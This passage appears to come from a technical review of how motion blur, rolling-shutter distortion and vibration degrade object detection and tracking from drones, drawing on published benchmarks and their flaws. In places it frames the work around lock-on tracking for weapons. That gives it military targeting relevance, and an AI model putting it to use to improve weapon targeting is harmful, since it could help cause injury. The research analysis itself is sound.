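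None of the three sets came with bounding boxes, so Sayed and Brostow ran a more accurate detector, DetectoRS, on the sharp frames and treated its boxes as correct. The scores therefore measure agreement with DetectoRS. If DetectoRS missed a car that Faster R-CNN found, the detection counted as a false alarm. The relative losses are more reliable than the scores, because the sharp and blurred versions were scored against the same boxes. On all three sets, the loss was close to or below the 44% that Faster R-CNN lost on COCO at the second exposure, so the longer simulated exposures were much harsher than the blur in these sets.

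### Drawing a box around a smeared object

An object that moves across the image during an exposure has no single correct bounding box. The box could mark the object's position at the start, its average position, or the whole area of the smear. COCO-C keeps the boxes from the sharp photographs, and *DREB-Net* (2024), a detector for blurred drone images, uses the sharp images' boxes for both training and testing.

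This shift can turn a successful detection into an error. Suppose a blur kernel smears an object 20 pixels to the right, starting from its original position, so that the object is on average 10 pixels to the right of its labeled box. Suppose also that the detector draws a box of the right size at that average position. If the object is 40 pixels wide, the IoU is 0.6 and the detection counts as correct. If it is 20 pixels wide, the IoU is only 0.33 and the detection counts as wrong.

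Sayed and Brostow centered each kernel so that the object's average position matched its original labeled box. They also tried expanding the boxes to cover every position the object occupied during the exposure.

Centering alone isn't enough for very small objects. With the 90° camera from the earlier example, a person half a meter wide and 60 meters away is about 5 pixels wide in the image. An 11-pixel smear stretches the person to about 16 pixels. Even if the smear is centered, a box around all of it has an IoU of only about 0.33 with the original box.

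The choice of box accounts for very little of the unmodified detector's losses on COCO. At the longest exposure, the detector scored 4.6 against the original boxes and 5.2 against the expanded ones. The choice matters more for a detector trained on blurred images, because it learns from the chosen boxes.

Expanding the box also affects tracking, because the larger box includes places that the object has already left. Sayed and Brostow argue that a box of the original size is no better for tracking, since the object may no longer be in the middle of the smear by the end of the exposure.

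### Five remedies

The study tested five kinds of remedy, each aimed at a different possible cause of the losses. The next table shows the COCO results for the unmodified detector and three of the alternatives, all scored against boxes of the original size.

| Share of the full path | Unmodified | Deblurring first | Training on blurred images | Specialized detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sharp) | 58.50 | 55.50 | 56.51 | 58.55 |
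| 1/25 | 50.95 | 49.18 | 54.93 | 56.57 |
| 1/10 | 32.59 | 42.13 | 52.44 | 53.83 |
| 1/5 | 15.75 | 30.31 | 46.85 | 47.74 |
| 1/2 | 8.75 | 12.72 | 37.56 | 40.21 |
| All | 4.58 | 6.26 | 31.37 | 35.93 |

**Deblurring.** The researchers first passed each image through a deblurring network from the makers of GOPRO. On COCO it helped most with moderate blur and slightly lowered the scores for sharp and barely blurred images. On blurred REDS frames it raised the score from 24.38 to 31.84. On RealBlur it barely changed the score for blurred images (from 29.00 to 28.76) but cut the score for sharp ones from 42.39 to 31.45.

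On GOPRO the score for blurred frames fell to 2.24, although the network had been trained on that set. The score for sharp frames also fell, from 35.85 to 10.58, so blur can't be the whole explanation. The supplement gives no cause, but it describes a second test, for which Sayed and Brostow averaged the GOPRO frames again themselves. On this new set, deblurring raised the score for blurred frames from 22.30 to 26.70 and left the score for sharp frames almost unchanged. The low scores on the standard set therefore probably came from an error in processing or scoring the images, and they are poor evidence against deblurring.

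**Squinting.** Straight motion removes detail in only one direction. To even this out, the researchers shrank the image along the direction of the smear, ran it through the first part of the detector, and stretched the result back. They gave the software the exact blur kernel, which an aircraft would have to estimate, but the score at the longest exposure was still 31.39, about the same as with ordinary training on blurred images.

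**General robustness methods.** AugMix, which trains a model on blends of differently altered copies of an image, raised the score at the second exposure from 32.59 to 38.07, but the score at the longest exposure was still only 8.21. Another method, which adjusts the network's internal statistics to each new image, lowered the score on sharp images to 52.10 and barely changed the results on blurred ones.

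Training on blurred images was far more effective than any of these methods, provided that the labels fitted the blur. Nine-tenths of the training images were blurred. Centering the blur kernels raised the score at the longest exposure from 25.66 to 31.37, and expanding the bounding boxes in both training and testing raised it further to 38.35. Some of that last gain may come from the scoring, because the same position error lowers the IoU less when the boxes are larger.

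**Specialized detectors.** The system that performed best in the table at every exposure used four detectors. One handled sharp images and short exposures, and each of the others handled one type of motion at long exposures. A small, fast network chose among them and picked the right category 93% of the time. The system kept its full accuracy on sharp images, and with expanded boxes it reached 43.78 at the longest exposure.

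Choosing the wrong detector can give poor results. The detector trained only on long, nearly straight blur scored just 14.84 on sharp images. On a vibrating drone, a sharp frame may follow a blurred one, so the system would depend heavily on choosing the right detector for every frame.

The specialized detectors gained less on images from outside the simulation. At the second exposure on COCO, they recovered 82% of the accuracy that the unmodified detector had lost. On GOPRO, RealBlur and REDS, where the unmodified detector had lost a similar or smaller share, they recovered only 40% to 47%. Adding a form of AugMix to the training raised this to about half. The researchers trained and tested the system on COCO with the same kind of simulated motion, so the COCO results probably overstate how well it would work on a real moving camera.

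### How newer detectors respond to blur

Newer detectors also lose accuracy to blur. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors on aerial photographs of people in search-and-rescue scenes: Faster R-CNN; YOLOv11, a fast single-stage detector; and RT-DETR, which uses the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, who are based at a high school, have released their code and results for others to check.

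The detectors were trained on sharp images, and linear motion blur was then added in a random direction. The SARD dataset contains frames of 640 by 640 pixels filmed from fairly low altitude, while HERIDAL contains frames of 4000 by 3000 pixels taken from high above wilderness. The table gives each detector's recall.

| Images and blur length | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
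| SARD, sharp | 0.879 | 0.888 | 0.891 |
| SARD, about 6 pixels | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.792 |
| SARD, 16 pixels | 0.398 | 0.329 | 0.478 |
| HERIDAL, sharp | 0.745 | 0.792 | 0.769 |
| HERIDAL, 36 pixels | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| HERIDAL, 100 pixels | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

The benchmark sets blur length in proportion to the frame, so the same severity level produces a much longer blur in pixels on HERIDAL than on SARD. The people in both sets are mostly of similar size in pixels, with bounding boxes equal in area to a square 32 to 96 pixels on a side. On SARD, a blur one-sixth to one-half as long as that side cut recall by about half. Even the mildest blur on HERIDAL ranged from about a third of the side to slightly more than its full length, and the detectors found almost no one.

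The ratio of blur to object size therefore seems to matter more than the blur length alone. Vinaykumar and Kamasani favor this explanation, but they did not test it by scaling the blur to the size of the people.

If detection depends on the ratio, the same camera movement can hide a person while leaving a vehicle detectable. In the earlier example, a turn smears a vehicle 60 meters away by about a quarter of its width. The same turn smears a person beside it by about twice the person's width, well into the range where recall collapsed on HERIDAL. This conclusion is extrapolated from only two datasets.

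The operator would get no warning of such a miss, because the output for a frame in which the detector misses everyone looks the same as for an empty scene. Vinaykumar and Kamasani conclude from all their tests, which also covered smoke, rain and darkness, that the detectors mostly miss people rather than misplace the boxes. The benchmark may understate misplacement, though, because it counts a box as a miss if its IoU with the true one falls below 0.5. On HERIDAL, the boxes around the people YOLOv11 still found had drifted even under the mildest blur. Their agreement with the boxes from the sharp images was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas on SARD it stayed at or above 0.78 under every kind of damage.

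These tests give no reason to expect transformers to resist motion blur better than other detectors. RT-DETR, a transformer, did worst of the three on SARD at 16 pixels. *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a benchmark of surveillance images, reports that YOLOX and RetinaNet, which have no transformer, handled motion blur better than the transformer models DETR and Deformable-DETR, but handled simulated snow worse. RTMDet, also without a transformer, did worse than YOLOX and RetinaNet under motion blur, so the type of network does not fully explain the difference. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), three YOLO detectors and RT-DETR all lost accuracy steadily as the damage became more severe, but that test mixed many types of damage and does not isolate motion blur.

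Larger models that accept written descriptions of what to look for also vary widely in how much accuracy they lose to blur. *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image* (Wu, 2025) tested six of them on COCO images blurred by averaging each pixel with its neighbors in a square. As the square grew from 4 to 12 pixels wide, scores on the stricter version of mAP fell from 35.2 to 26.0 for the larger OWLv2 model, from 28.7 to 15.1 for Grounding DINO, and from 19.8 to 8.7 for Detic.

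Square blur removes detail in every direction, so these figures do not directly measure the losses caused by motion. The scores on the original images are also doubtful. Both OWLv2 models scored higher after mild blur than on the originals, as they did after mild compression and changes of brightness. A difference in how the originals were scored is a more likely explanation than a real benefit from damaging the images. Comparing the blur levels with each other avoids this problem.

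Deblurring may also have improved since 2020. In *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025), the detector YOLOv8 scored 50.8 on motion-blurred images and 80.1 when a restoration network called ConvIR processed them first. However, the restoration methods were trained on the same kind of artificial blur as in the test images. Sayed and Brostow got weaker results on images from outside their simulation, so this gain needs to be confirmed on real blur.

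### Noise, uneven blur and other gaps

Blur is rarely the only defect in images taken from an aircraft. Distance reduces the number of pixels on a target, and weak light adds noise. Bergstrom and Messinger (2024) studied resolution, blur and noise together in *Image quality and object detection performance*. They measured the mAP of detectors trained only on high-quality images and of detectors trained further on degraded images.

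They also asked whether the general image quality equation, which estimates how useful an overhead image is to a human analyst, could predict these scores. Its terms include the ground distance covered by one pixel, the sharpness of edges, and the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A version that worked for detectors would let engineers estimate a drone's recognition accuracy from measurable properties of its camera. Bergstrom and Messinger cite evidence that software and human observers may judge image quality differently, so a formula designed for people might not work for detectors.

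Most artificial blur adds no noise and can even reduce the noise already in an image. In a real camera, motion blurs the light before the sensor adds its noise, so the noise stays sharp. In a laboratory test, the software blurs a finished photograph along with any noise it contains. Averaging 16 neighboring pixels cuts random noise to about a quarter. An artificially blurred image can therefore be less noisy than a real one with the same blur.

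Shortening the exposure reduces blur but also lets in less light. In *AegisBench*, cutting the light to a third and adding the corresponding noise reduced YOLOv11's recall on SARD to 0.184, lower than its 0.478 under 16 pixels of blur. The comparison isn't exact because the images stayed dark, whereas a real camera might brighten them electronically. Vinaykumar and Kamasani applied each type of damage separately, so their results don't show how well a detector works on an image that is both dark and blurred.

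Another weakness is that the software usually applies one blur kernel to the whole image. This is reasonable for a small area near the center when the camera turns, but not for a dive, sideways flight or rotation about the lens axis, which smear different parts of the image by different amounts. A single kernel also can't reproduce rolling-shutter distortion or the separate blur of a moving vehicle.

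Apart from *AegisBench*, most of these tests used everyday photographs or video taken near the ground. A person or car often fills much more of the frame in these images than it would from a drone at 60 meters. If the ratio of blur to object size matters as much as the aerial results suggest, the same number of pixels of blur should harm recognition more in drone images than the COCO scores imply.

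The tests also score each image separately, so a low score on blurred frames may overstate the loss over a whole video. On an aircraft, software can sometimes find a missed object in the next sharp frame, but not during a long run of blurred frames, such as in a turn.

Finally, these scores seldom distinguish missed vehicles from misclassified ones. Sayed and Brostow report only mAP, which combines the two errors, and *AegisBench* tests detection of only one class, people. The prediction that blur makes vehicles hard to identify before it makes them hard to detect therefore remains open. Testing it would require blurring images of several similar vehicle types and counting missed and misclassified vehicles separately at each blur length.

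## Experiments on rolling shutter

The tests with artificial blur assume that the sensor records the whole picture at once. However, Xiang, Xia and Zhang (2018) write in *Mini-Unmanned Aerial Vehicle-Based Remote Sensing* that most drones carry low-cost rolling-shutter cameras. Rolling-shutter distortion could affect a detector differently from blur because it shifts fine detail instead of removing it.

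*Scanline-Aware Animatable Gaussian Avatars from Rolling-Shutter Videos* (2026) explains the difference between motion blur and rolling-shutter distortion using a stack of sharp frames taken in quick succession. Averaging the frames produces motion blur. Taking each row from a different frame, according to when the sensor reads that row, produces rolling-shutter distortion. Researchers can therefore create the distortion without blur and test it separately.

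### One picture from 1,080 frames

Hu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Roll*, used this method to test how well software detects pedestrians. They wanted to know whether devices with limited power, such as drones, could skip the processing that corrects rolling-shutter distortion. They found no public dataset for this purpose that paired rolling-shutter pictures with undistorted ones, so they rendered their own in Unreal Engine 5, a program for making video games.

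Their virtual city had 40 street scenes with random crowds. They showed each scene at five times of day and from five camera positions, for 1,000 combinations. For each one, the engine rendered 1,080 frames, each 1,080 rows high, at 32,400 frames per second. The first frame served as the global-shutter picture. For the rolling-shutter picture, the researchers took the top row from the first frame, the second row from the second frame, and so on to the bottom row. The 1,080 frames span 1/30 of a second, so the simulated readout time is 33 milliseconds, the same as Pix4D lists for the DJI Phantom 3 and 4.

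The pedestrians walked at up to 2 meters per second in one pair of datasets and moved ten times as fast in the other. Each dataset had 800 pictures for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. The researchers took the detectors YOLOv8 and DETR, a transformer model, both already trained on COCO, and trained them further on each dataset. The next table compares the scores when the training and test pictures used the same type of shutter.

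| Detector and speed of pedestrians | mAP@0.5, global | mAP@0.5, rolling | Stricter mAP, global | Stricter mAP, rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, normal | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| DETR, normal | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| YOLOv8, ten times faster | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| DETR, ten times faster | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the type of shutter made almost no difference to the detectors' scores. Under the stricter version of mAP, both detectors scored lower on the rolling-shutter pictures. Hu and colleagues conclude that software can often find people without correcting the distortion, but distorted bodies make it harder to place a bounding box exactly.

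DETR's recall at normal speed also fell, from 0.51 to 0.40, which is further evidence of misplaced boxes rather than missed people. The recall figures must use a stricter threshold than 0.5, because a detector that finds only 51% of the people can't reach an mAP@0.5 of 0.72.

### Did the shutter cause the lower scores?

At walking speed, the distortion is probably too small to explain why YOLOv8's strict score fell by more than a quarter. The average box around a pedestrian in the slower rolling-shutter training set covers 7,725 square pixels. If the box is two and a half times as tall as it is wide, it measures about 56 by 139 pixels. The simulated sensor reads 139 rows in 4.3 milliseconds, and a person walking at 2 meters per second moves less than a centimeter in that time. For a person 1.7 meters tall, that shifts the feet relative to the head by about 0.7 pixels.

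The labels are a more likely cause. The engine drew the boxes on the global-shutter pictures automatically, while people drew those on the rolling-shutter pictures by hand. At normal speed, the hand-drawn boxes were 29% smaller on average (7,725 square pixels against 10,847). Motion can't explain this difference in size, because a pedestrian moves less than 7 centimeters during the readout. Hu and colleagues also attribute the difference to the labeling methods, though they call it minor.

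A difference in average box size doesn't necessarily lower the score, since a detector trained on smaller boxes can learn to draw smaller boxes. Inconsistent labels are harder to learn from, because the detector can't predict whether a person will have drawn a given box tightly or loosely. Errors of a few pixels make little difference at a threshold of 0.5 but a large one at 0.9. Inconsistent hand-drawn boxes would therefore produce the pattern in the table, with equal scores at 0.5 and a gap under the stricter version.

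The results for faster pedestrians also suggest that the gap comes from the labels rather than the distortion. If distortion were the cause, the gap should widen when people move ten times as fast, but it narrows from 0.16 to 0.13 for YOLOv8 and from 0.12 to 0.05 for DETR. The boxes in the faster pair of datasets also differ less, by 4% in average area. The comparison isn't fully reliable, though, because scores were higher overall in the faster datasets. Hu and colleagues suspect that the people there happened to be closer to the camera, which would make them easier to detect.

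A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the shutter matters. The researchers mixed fast and slow pedestrians and tested YOLOv8 on rolling-shutter pictures. A model trained on rolling-shutter pictures reached an mAP@0.5 of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for one trained on global-shutter pictures. The model trained on global-shutter pictures missed more people (recall of 0.67 against 0.75) and raised more false alarms (precision of 0.80 against 0.90). The model trained on rolling-shutter pictures still reached an mAP@0.5 of 0.80 when the test included both types of pictures.

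The shutter may not explain the whole difference. If it did, that would be a serious warning for drones, since developers often train models on one camera's pictures and use them on another's. But here, too, the model trained on global-shutter pictures had learned from software-drawn boxes, and the researchers judged it against hand-drawn ones. At normal speed, a hand-drawn box of average size lying entirely inside a software-drawn box of average size has an IoU of 0.71 with it. It would pass at thresholds up to 0.70 and fail at higher ones. The difference in labels can therefore explain part of the strict-score loss (0.23 against 0.35), but the drop at the 0.5 threshold needs another cause.

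The distortion could be the cause, but the study can't confirm this because it doesn't report how the model trained on global-shutter pictures scores on mixed-speed global-shutter pictures. Without that baseline, a model that is weaker in general can't be distinguished from one that does worse because of the rolling shutter. The strict score of 0.35 for the model trained on rolling-shutter pictures is also odd, because it is lower than YOLOv8's score on either speed alone (0.44 and 0.59).

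YOLOv8 trained only on COCO produced even odder results. At normal speed, it scored 0.12 on the undistorted pictures and 0.67 on the distorted ones. A detector trained on ordinary photographs should not do better on distorted pictures, especially when the distortion is less than a pixel. Something other than the shutter must have differed between the two sets or between the ways the researchers scored them. Software-drawn boxes that did not match the visible people could explain the 0.12, but the detector scored only 0.05 on both of the faster datasets, including the one with hand-drawn boxes. Hu and colleagues use the low scores to argue for training on pictures suited to the task, but do not explain why the scores differ so much between shutters.

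The test sets were also small, with 100 pictures and about three people per picture, so a few extra misses would shift a score by 0.01 or 0.02. The finding that the shutter hardly affects mAP@0.5 after suitable training is more reliable than the gap in the strict score, because it holds for both detectors and both speeds and depends less on exactly where annotators drew the boxes.

### From moving people to a moving camera

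In these scenes the people moved and the camera stayed still, whereas on a drone the camera's own movement skews the whole picture, including buildings and parked vehicles. The faster pedestrians still give a rough idea of how a steady lean affects a detector. By the same calculation as before, an average-sized person in that rolling-shutter set shifts by about 10 pixels between head and feet, a lean of 3.5°. The example camera with a 20-millisecond readout time would cause the same lean when turning at about 200° per second.

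YOLOv8 scored 0.99 on those pictures at the 0.5 threshold, so a lean of a few degrees probably does little to hinder finding people, provided that the training pictures contain it. The test included only pedestrians, so it is unknown whether the same is true of telling vehicle types apart.

Light aircraft can turn much faster. *Rolling Shutter Relative Pose Estimation Made Practical* (2026) gives 10 radians per second as an example rotation rate for aggressive drone flight. At that rate, a drone rotates by 17° during a frame readout of 30 milliseconds. In a sideways turn, this would shift the bottom row of the example camera's picture by roughly 190 pixels relative to the top and make upright edges lean by about 15°. The paper estimates that a hand-held camera moves 10 to 100 times less during readout, so tests on hand-held video reveal little about the hardest maneuvers.

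Each pedestrian in the simulation leans in one direction, whereas vibration makes an object's outline wavy. A detector might learn to ignore a constant lean and still fail on a vehicle with a wavy outline. Unmanned Systems Technology's *How Rolling Shutters Propeller Imbalances Distort UAV Footage*, which relays an overview by the company Tyto Robotics, traces this wobble to unbalanced propellers and motors. According to the overview, the vibration also wears out parts, which causes more vibration. A detector tested on a new aircraft could therefore face worse pictures later.

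No published study appears to measure how rolling-shutter distortion by itself affects recognition from a moving or vibrating drone. Footage from a real drone can't easily isolate the effect, because the same motion also causes blur and changes the view. Researchers could adapt Hu and colleagues' method by moving the virtual camera along a recorded path of drone vibration and assembling the rows as before. The engine could also draw both sets of boxes, since it computes where every object is when the sensor reads each row, and this would remove the problem with hand-drawn labels.

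### Does correcting the picture help recognition?

Correction software estimates how far the scene moved before the sensor read each row and shifts the pixels back. Researchers have published many such methods and mostly judge them by how closely the corrected image resembles an undistorted one. *Single Image Rolling Shutter Removal with Diffusion Models*, by Yang, Li and colleagues, measures peak signal-to-noise ratio, structural similarity and the error in the estimated shifts. *Joint Appearance and Motion Learning for Efficient Rolling Shutter Correction* (2023) reports real-time speed and a gain of 4.7 decibels in peak signal-to-noise ratio on real images. None of these measures shows whether a detector finds more objects in the corrected images.

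Correcting a picture may make it look better without improving detection. If a detector already tolerates a slight lean, as the mAP@0.5 scores suggest, straightening the picture gains little. The correction can also introduce errors. *StableMotion* (2025) instructs an AI model to grade corrected pictures and deduct points for torn or duplicated content and for "hallucinated or missing objects". On a weapon, a missing or invented object matters far more than a slightly bent wall, but it might barely change an average similarity score if it covers only a few hundred pixels.

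In the most thorough recent test, *Moment-Reenacting* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined a rolling-shutter picture, which is sharp but distorted, with a global-shutter picture, which is blurred but not skewed. Beam splitters gave both cameras the same view, and a third camera recorded 500 sharp frames a second as a reference. The team filmed 84 street scenes with this setup and also made a synthetic dataset by averaging frames and combining rows.

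The correction network worked poorly on real pictures when trained on synthetic ones. On the team's real test scenes, the uncorrected rolling-shutter pictures scored 19.1 decibels against the reference and the blurred ones 21.0. The network scored 21.5 when trained on synthetic data and 31.3 when trained on real data. On further scenes filmed with different cameras, the synthetically trained network scored 24.1, below the 25.4 of the uncorrected rolling-shutter pictures. Simulated distortion can therefore be a poor substitute for real distortion, at least for training correction software, and this also weakens any conclusion about real cameras drawn from rendered pedestrians.

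Ji and colleagues also ran other vision software on the images before and after correction, including a program that divides an image into separate objects. They describe better results after correction but give only example images, not detection scores. Their full network took 1.3 seconds on a desktop graphics card to produce nine frames of 256 by 256 pixels. A drone diving at 30 meters per second would travel about 39 meters in that time.

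An aircraft can avoid some of this computation by measuring its own motion instead of inferring it from the picture. *IMU-Assisted Learning of Single-View Rolling Shutter Correction* (2020) uses readings from an inertial measurement unit, which combines accelerometers and gyroscopes, and reports better correction on real images. It also reports gains for software that estimates the camera's path, which is a different task from recognizing objects.

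Skydio already sells a correction of this general kind, which uses the velocity of its X10 drone and the distance to the scene to correct still images for three-dimensional mapping. Velocity and distance are enough to calculate the skew from steady flight. To correct the wobble from a camera that rocks back and forth during readout, the software would also need the camera's rotation at many moments within each frame.

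## Tests on footage from aircraft that shake and maneuver

Real footage combines disturbances that laboratory tests keep separate, such as blur, sudden jumps and changes of size. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far are Modern Trackers from UAV-Anti-UAV?*, labeled such difficulties in 1,810 videos of flying drones, filmed from other drones. In 1,018 videos, the target moved further than its own size between frames. In 1,324, its bounding box shrank to less than half or grew to more than double, and in 567 it left the frame completely. Because the first two counts total 2,342, at least 532 videos must contain both difficulties.

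However, these frames have no sharp copies to compare them with. If a detector misses a truck in a blurred frame, the truck may also be small, badly lit or half hidden by a tree. Researchers can measure the total loss of accuracy, but they can estimate how much of it comes from camera motion only indirectly, by checking whether errors coincide with shaking or whether correcting for the camera's motion removes them.

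*On-Board Visual Tracking with Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)* (Qadir, Neubert and Semke, 2012) describes an early trial of a lock-on tracker for a 22-kilogram drone. An operator selected an object, and the software searched for that patch of the image, in 36 rotated versions, near the object's predicted position in each new frame. It accepted a match only if the correlation was at least 0.9. The team had not yet flown the system, so they mounted the aircraft on a truck and drove at 24 kilometers per hour, with the target about 80 meters away. Tracking failed when the truck started or stopped, because vibration blurred the images. The tracker soon recovered because the software widened its search after each failed match. On a busy road, a wider search would also take in more vehicles that resemble the target.

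### Following one object from a flapping-wing aircraft

*BioDrone* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests single-object tracking under heavy shaking, using videos filmed from an aircraft that flaps its wings. The aircraft has a wingspan of 1.5 meters, beats its wings up to four times a second and flies at 5 to 100 meters. The collection has 600 videos, which last 17 seconds on average and total 304,209 frames. Annotators marked the target by hand throughout. About half the videos follow a person and half follow a vehicle.

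This aircraft's wingbeat shakes the camera much more slowly than a multirotor's rotors do. At four beats a second, one wingbeat spans at least seven frames, and an exposure of 1/100 of a second covers no more than 4% of the beat. The wingbeat therefore mostly shifts the picture from frame to frame, although a wide swing can also blur it. This makes BioDrone better evidence about sudden jumps in the picture than about the rapid vibration that smears or bends it.

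Zhao and colleagues assessed the shaking from the images rather than from motion sensors. They calculated how far the target moved between frames relative to its size, how strongly each whole frame correlated with the one before, and how much fine detail the target's box contained. These measures do not isolate the camera's motion. The movement between frames includes the target's own motion, as the researchers acknowledge, and a plain white van would show little fine detail even if the camera were still.

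A further problem is that dividing by the target's size gives smaller targets higher values for the same camera movement. If the camera jerks the picture by 20 pixels, the measure is 1.0 for a target 20 pixels across and 0.5 for one 40 pixels across. Zhang and colleagues used a related measure, relative speed, to compare benchmarks. It averaged 0.79 in their drone-to-drone videos, 0.46 in UAV123, which shows ground targets filmed from drones, and 0.72 in Anti-UAV318, which was filmed by nearly motionless cameras on the ground. A high value can therefore come from a fast or small target without any camera shake.

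Zhao and colleagues ran 20 existing trackers with their developers' original settings, so the results measure how well trackers built on other footage perform on video from this aircraft. In the main test, the trackers received no help after the first frame of each of the 200 test videos. In a second test, the software gave a tracker the correct box again whenever it had failed for ten frames in a row. The table shows some of the results. Its last two rows are for trackers that the researchers retrained partly on BioDrone.

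| Tracker | Frames with the center within 20 pixels | Mean IoU | Restarts per video in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| KCF | 5% | 0.05 | 14.0 |
| SiamRPN++ | 32% | 0.24 | 5.0 |
| MixFormer | 46% | 0.40 | 3.3 |
| SiamRCNN | 47% | 0.39 | 4.5 |
| KeepTrack | 50% | 0.42 | 3.1 |
| KeepTrack, retrained | 54% | 0.46 | 2.7 |
| UAV-KT, retrained | 55% | 0.47 | 2.6 |

KeepTrack, which also follows similar-looking objects to avoid confusing them with the target, was the best of the existing trackers, but it placed the target's center within 20 pixels of its true position in only half the frames. In the second test, it needed a restart about every five and a half seconds, and its longest unbroken run averaged 170 frames, or just under six seconds.

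Survival time matters more for lock-on tracking than an average score, because an operator may approve a target and then look away. *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications* (2026), a study financed by the French defense ministry's innovation agency, includes normalized time to failure among its measures. Neither survival time nor an average score shows whether a failed tracker is stuck on an empty patch of road or has moved to a neighboring car.

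Trackers seem to do better when they update their model of the target during the video. ATOM and DiMP, which do this, placed the target's center within 20 pixels of its true position in 34% and 38% of frames. SiamRPN++, published in the same year, compares each frame with a stored view of the target and did so in 32%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that updating helps a tracker adapt as the target's appearance changes. However, a tracker that has slipped onto another vehicle may start learning that vehicle's appearance.

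Zhao and colleagues write that leading trackers follow a target for thousands of frames on general benchmarks, where the footage is steadier, but mostly lose it after tens of frames on BioDrone. They support this with selected examples and charts of the footage's properties, but don't list the trackers' scores on the other benchmarks. BioDrone's targets are also smaller than those in the other collections. Most trackers did worse in dim light than in bright light, and worse on people than on vehicles, a difference the researchers attribute to size. Scores fell as targets moved faster, but the motion measure depends on target size, so this result may partly reflect small targets.

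The researchers' own tracker, UAV-KT, extends KeepTrack with features from an earlier layer of the network, which preserve more detail in small targets. That change alone raised the share of frames tracked to within 20 pixels from 50.4% to 51.3%. Retraining KeepTrack's base tracker on equal parts of BioDrone and two general collections raised it to 53.8%, and the two changes together raised it to 55.4%, so most of the gain came from training on shaky footage. However, retraining the part of KeepTrack that matches candidate objects between frames lowered the share slightly, to 49.6%. The training and test videos came from the same aircraft, so the improvement may be smaller on another one.

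### Following many objects during hard maneuvers

DynUAV, the benchmark from Ye and colleagues, tests whether software can find every object and keep track of its identity, whereas BioDrone tests tracking of one marked object. DynUAV has 42 videos with 37,893 frames and more than 1.7 million bounding boxes, or about 45 per frame. The pilots circled scenes, turned, changed speed, and flew toward objects and away again, by day and at night. The eight object classes include excavators, bulldozers and cranes as well as ordinary traffic and people.

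To show how much objects move in the image, Ye and colleagues calculated the IoU between an object's boxes in adjacent frames. If the example camera from the earlier calculations records 30 frames a second and turns at 10° per second, the picture shifts by about 4 pixels per frame, and a stationary vehicle 43 pixels wide has an IoU of 0.84 with its previous box. At 100° per second, the shift is 37 pixels and the IoU drops to 0.07. A tracker that expects each object near its last position then has almost no overlap to use for matching the boxes.

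An object's boxes in adjacent frames overlap less on average in DynUAV than in the other datasets that Ye and colleagues compared, and the overlap varies more. DynUAV also has the largest share of objects whose adjacent boxes do not overlap at all. Camera motion is only part of the explanation, because the same shift reduces the overlap more for a small object, and the average object in DynUAV fills 0.12% of the picture, less than half the share in VisDrone.

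The overlap also depends on the interval between frames, and the published frame counts are inconsistent. Ye and colleagues report that the shortest video has 1,076 frames, so the 42 videos should contain more than 45,000 frames, but the published total is 37,893. The total may leave out frames without labels. If the overlap calculation also skipped those frames, the motion would look more violent than it was.

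#### How HOTA combines detection and identity

The main score for the trackers is Higher Order Tracking Accuracy (HOTA), which combines detection accuracy (DetA) with association accuracy (AssA). At a given IoU threshold, DetA is the number of correct boxes divided by the total number of correct, missed and false boxes. AssA measures how consistently a tracker identifies each object over time. Each correct box gets a score equal to the number of frames in which the predicted track and the object's true track coincide, divided by the number of frames covered by either track. AssA is the average of these scores over all correct boxes. HOTA is the square root of DetA × AssA, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.

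If a tracker finds a truck in all 100 frames of a video but gives it a new identity halfway through, DetA is 1. Each predicted track covers only half of the true one, so AssA is 0.5 and HOTA is about 0.71. An older score, Multiple Object Tracking Accuracy (MOTA), subtracts misses, false alarms and identity switches, as a share of all true boxes, from 1. MOTA would be 0.99 in this example because it counts an identity switch the same as one missed box, even though for a weapon that switch could be the most serious error in the video.

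Ye and colleagues tested 11 trackers on seven videos. Every tracker received boxes from the same detector, YOLOv11, which the researchers had trained on DynUAV. The table gives five of the results, with scores out of 100.

| Tracker | HOTA | DetA | AssA | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackTrack | 62.74 | 57.65 | 68.89 | 256 |
| AdapTrack | 62.33 | 58.84 | 66.71 | 583 |
| StrongSORT | 60.87 | 59.38 | 63.15 | 1,394 |
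| ByteTrack | 53.59 | 54.90 | 53.08 | 3,136 |
| U2MOT | 51.47 | 49.97 | 53.90 | 6,452 |

TrackTrack had the highest HOTA of the 11 trackers, mainly because it kept identities best. It still missed about 27% of the true boxes in the test videos, or about 71,000 of the roughly 263,000 implied by the published error counts. U2MOT made 25 times as many identity switches as TrackTrack from the same detections, so the choice of tracker can matter a great deal even with the same detector.

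#### How much of the error comes from camera motion?

The closest thing to a controlled test of camera motion is an experiment by Ye and colleagues, who ran three trackers on the same footage with and without motion compensation. Motion compensation estimates how the whole picture moved between two frames and adjusts each object's expected position to match. It cut AdapTrack's identity switches from 1,123 to 583 and raised its HOTA from 56.99 to 62.33. TrackTrack's switches fell from 439 to 256, but U2MOT's fell only from 6,731 to 6,452.

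Uncorrected camera motion accounted for over 40% of the switches for two of the trackers. Compensation helped most in videos with severe camera movement, such as one with frequent panning, and helped little in calmer ones, which supports the view that camera motion caused the errors. But compensation cannot restore detail lost to blur or bring back an object that has left the frame, so the experiment does not measure all the harm that motion does.

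Compensation also reduced AdapTrack's missed boxes by about 12,600, while false alarms rose by about 1,600. Ye and colleagues attribute the occasional extra false alarms to errors introduced when the software warps the picture. They may also occur because a tracker that loses fewer tracks reports more boxes, both right and wrong.

Identity switches were worst in videos of an overpass and a campus entrance, which combined complex camera movement with small objects and long obstructions. According to Ye and colleagues, the trackers failed mainly because they could not recognize an object after a long obstruction or treated it as a new object when the viewpoint changed sharply.

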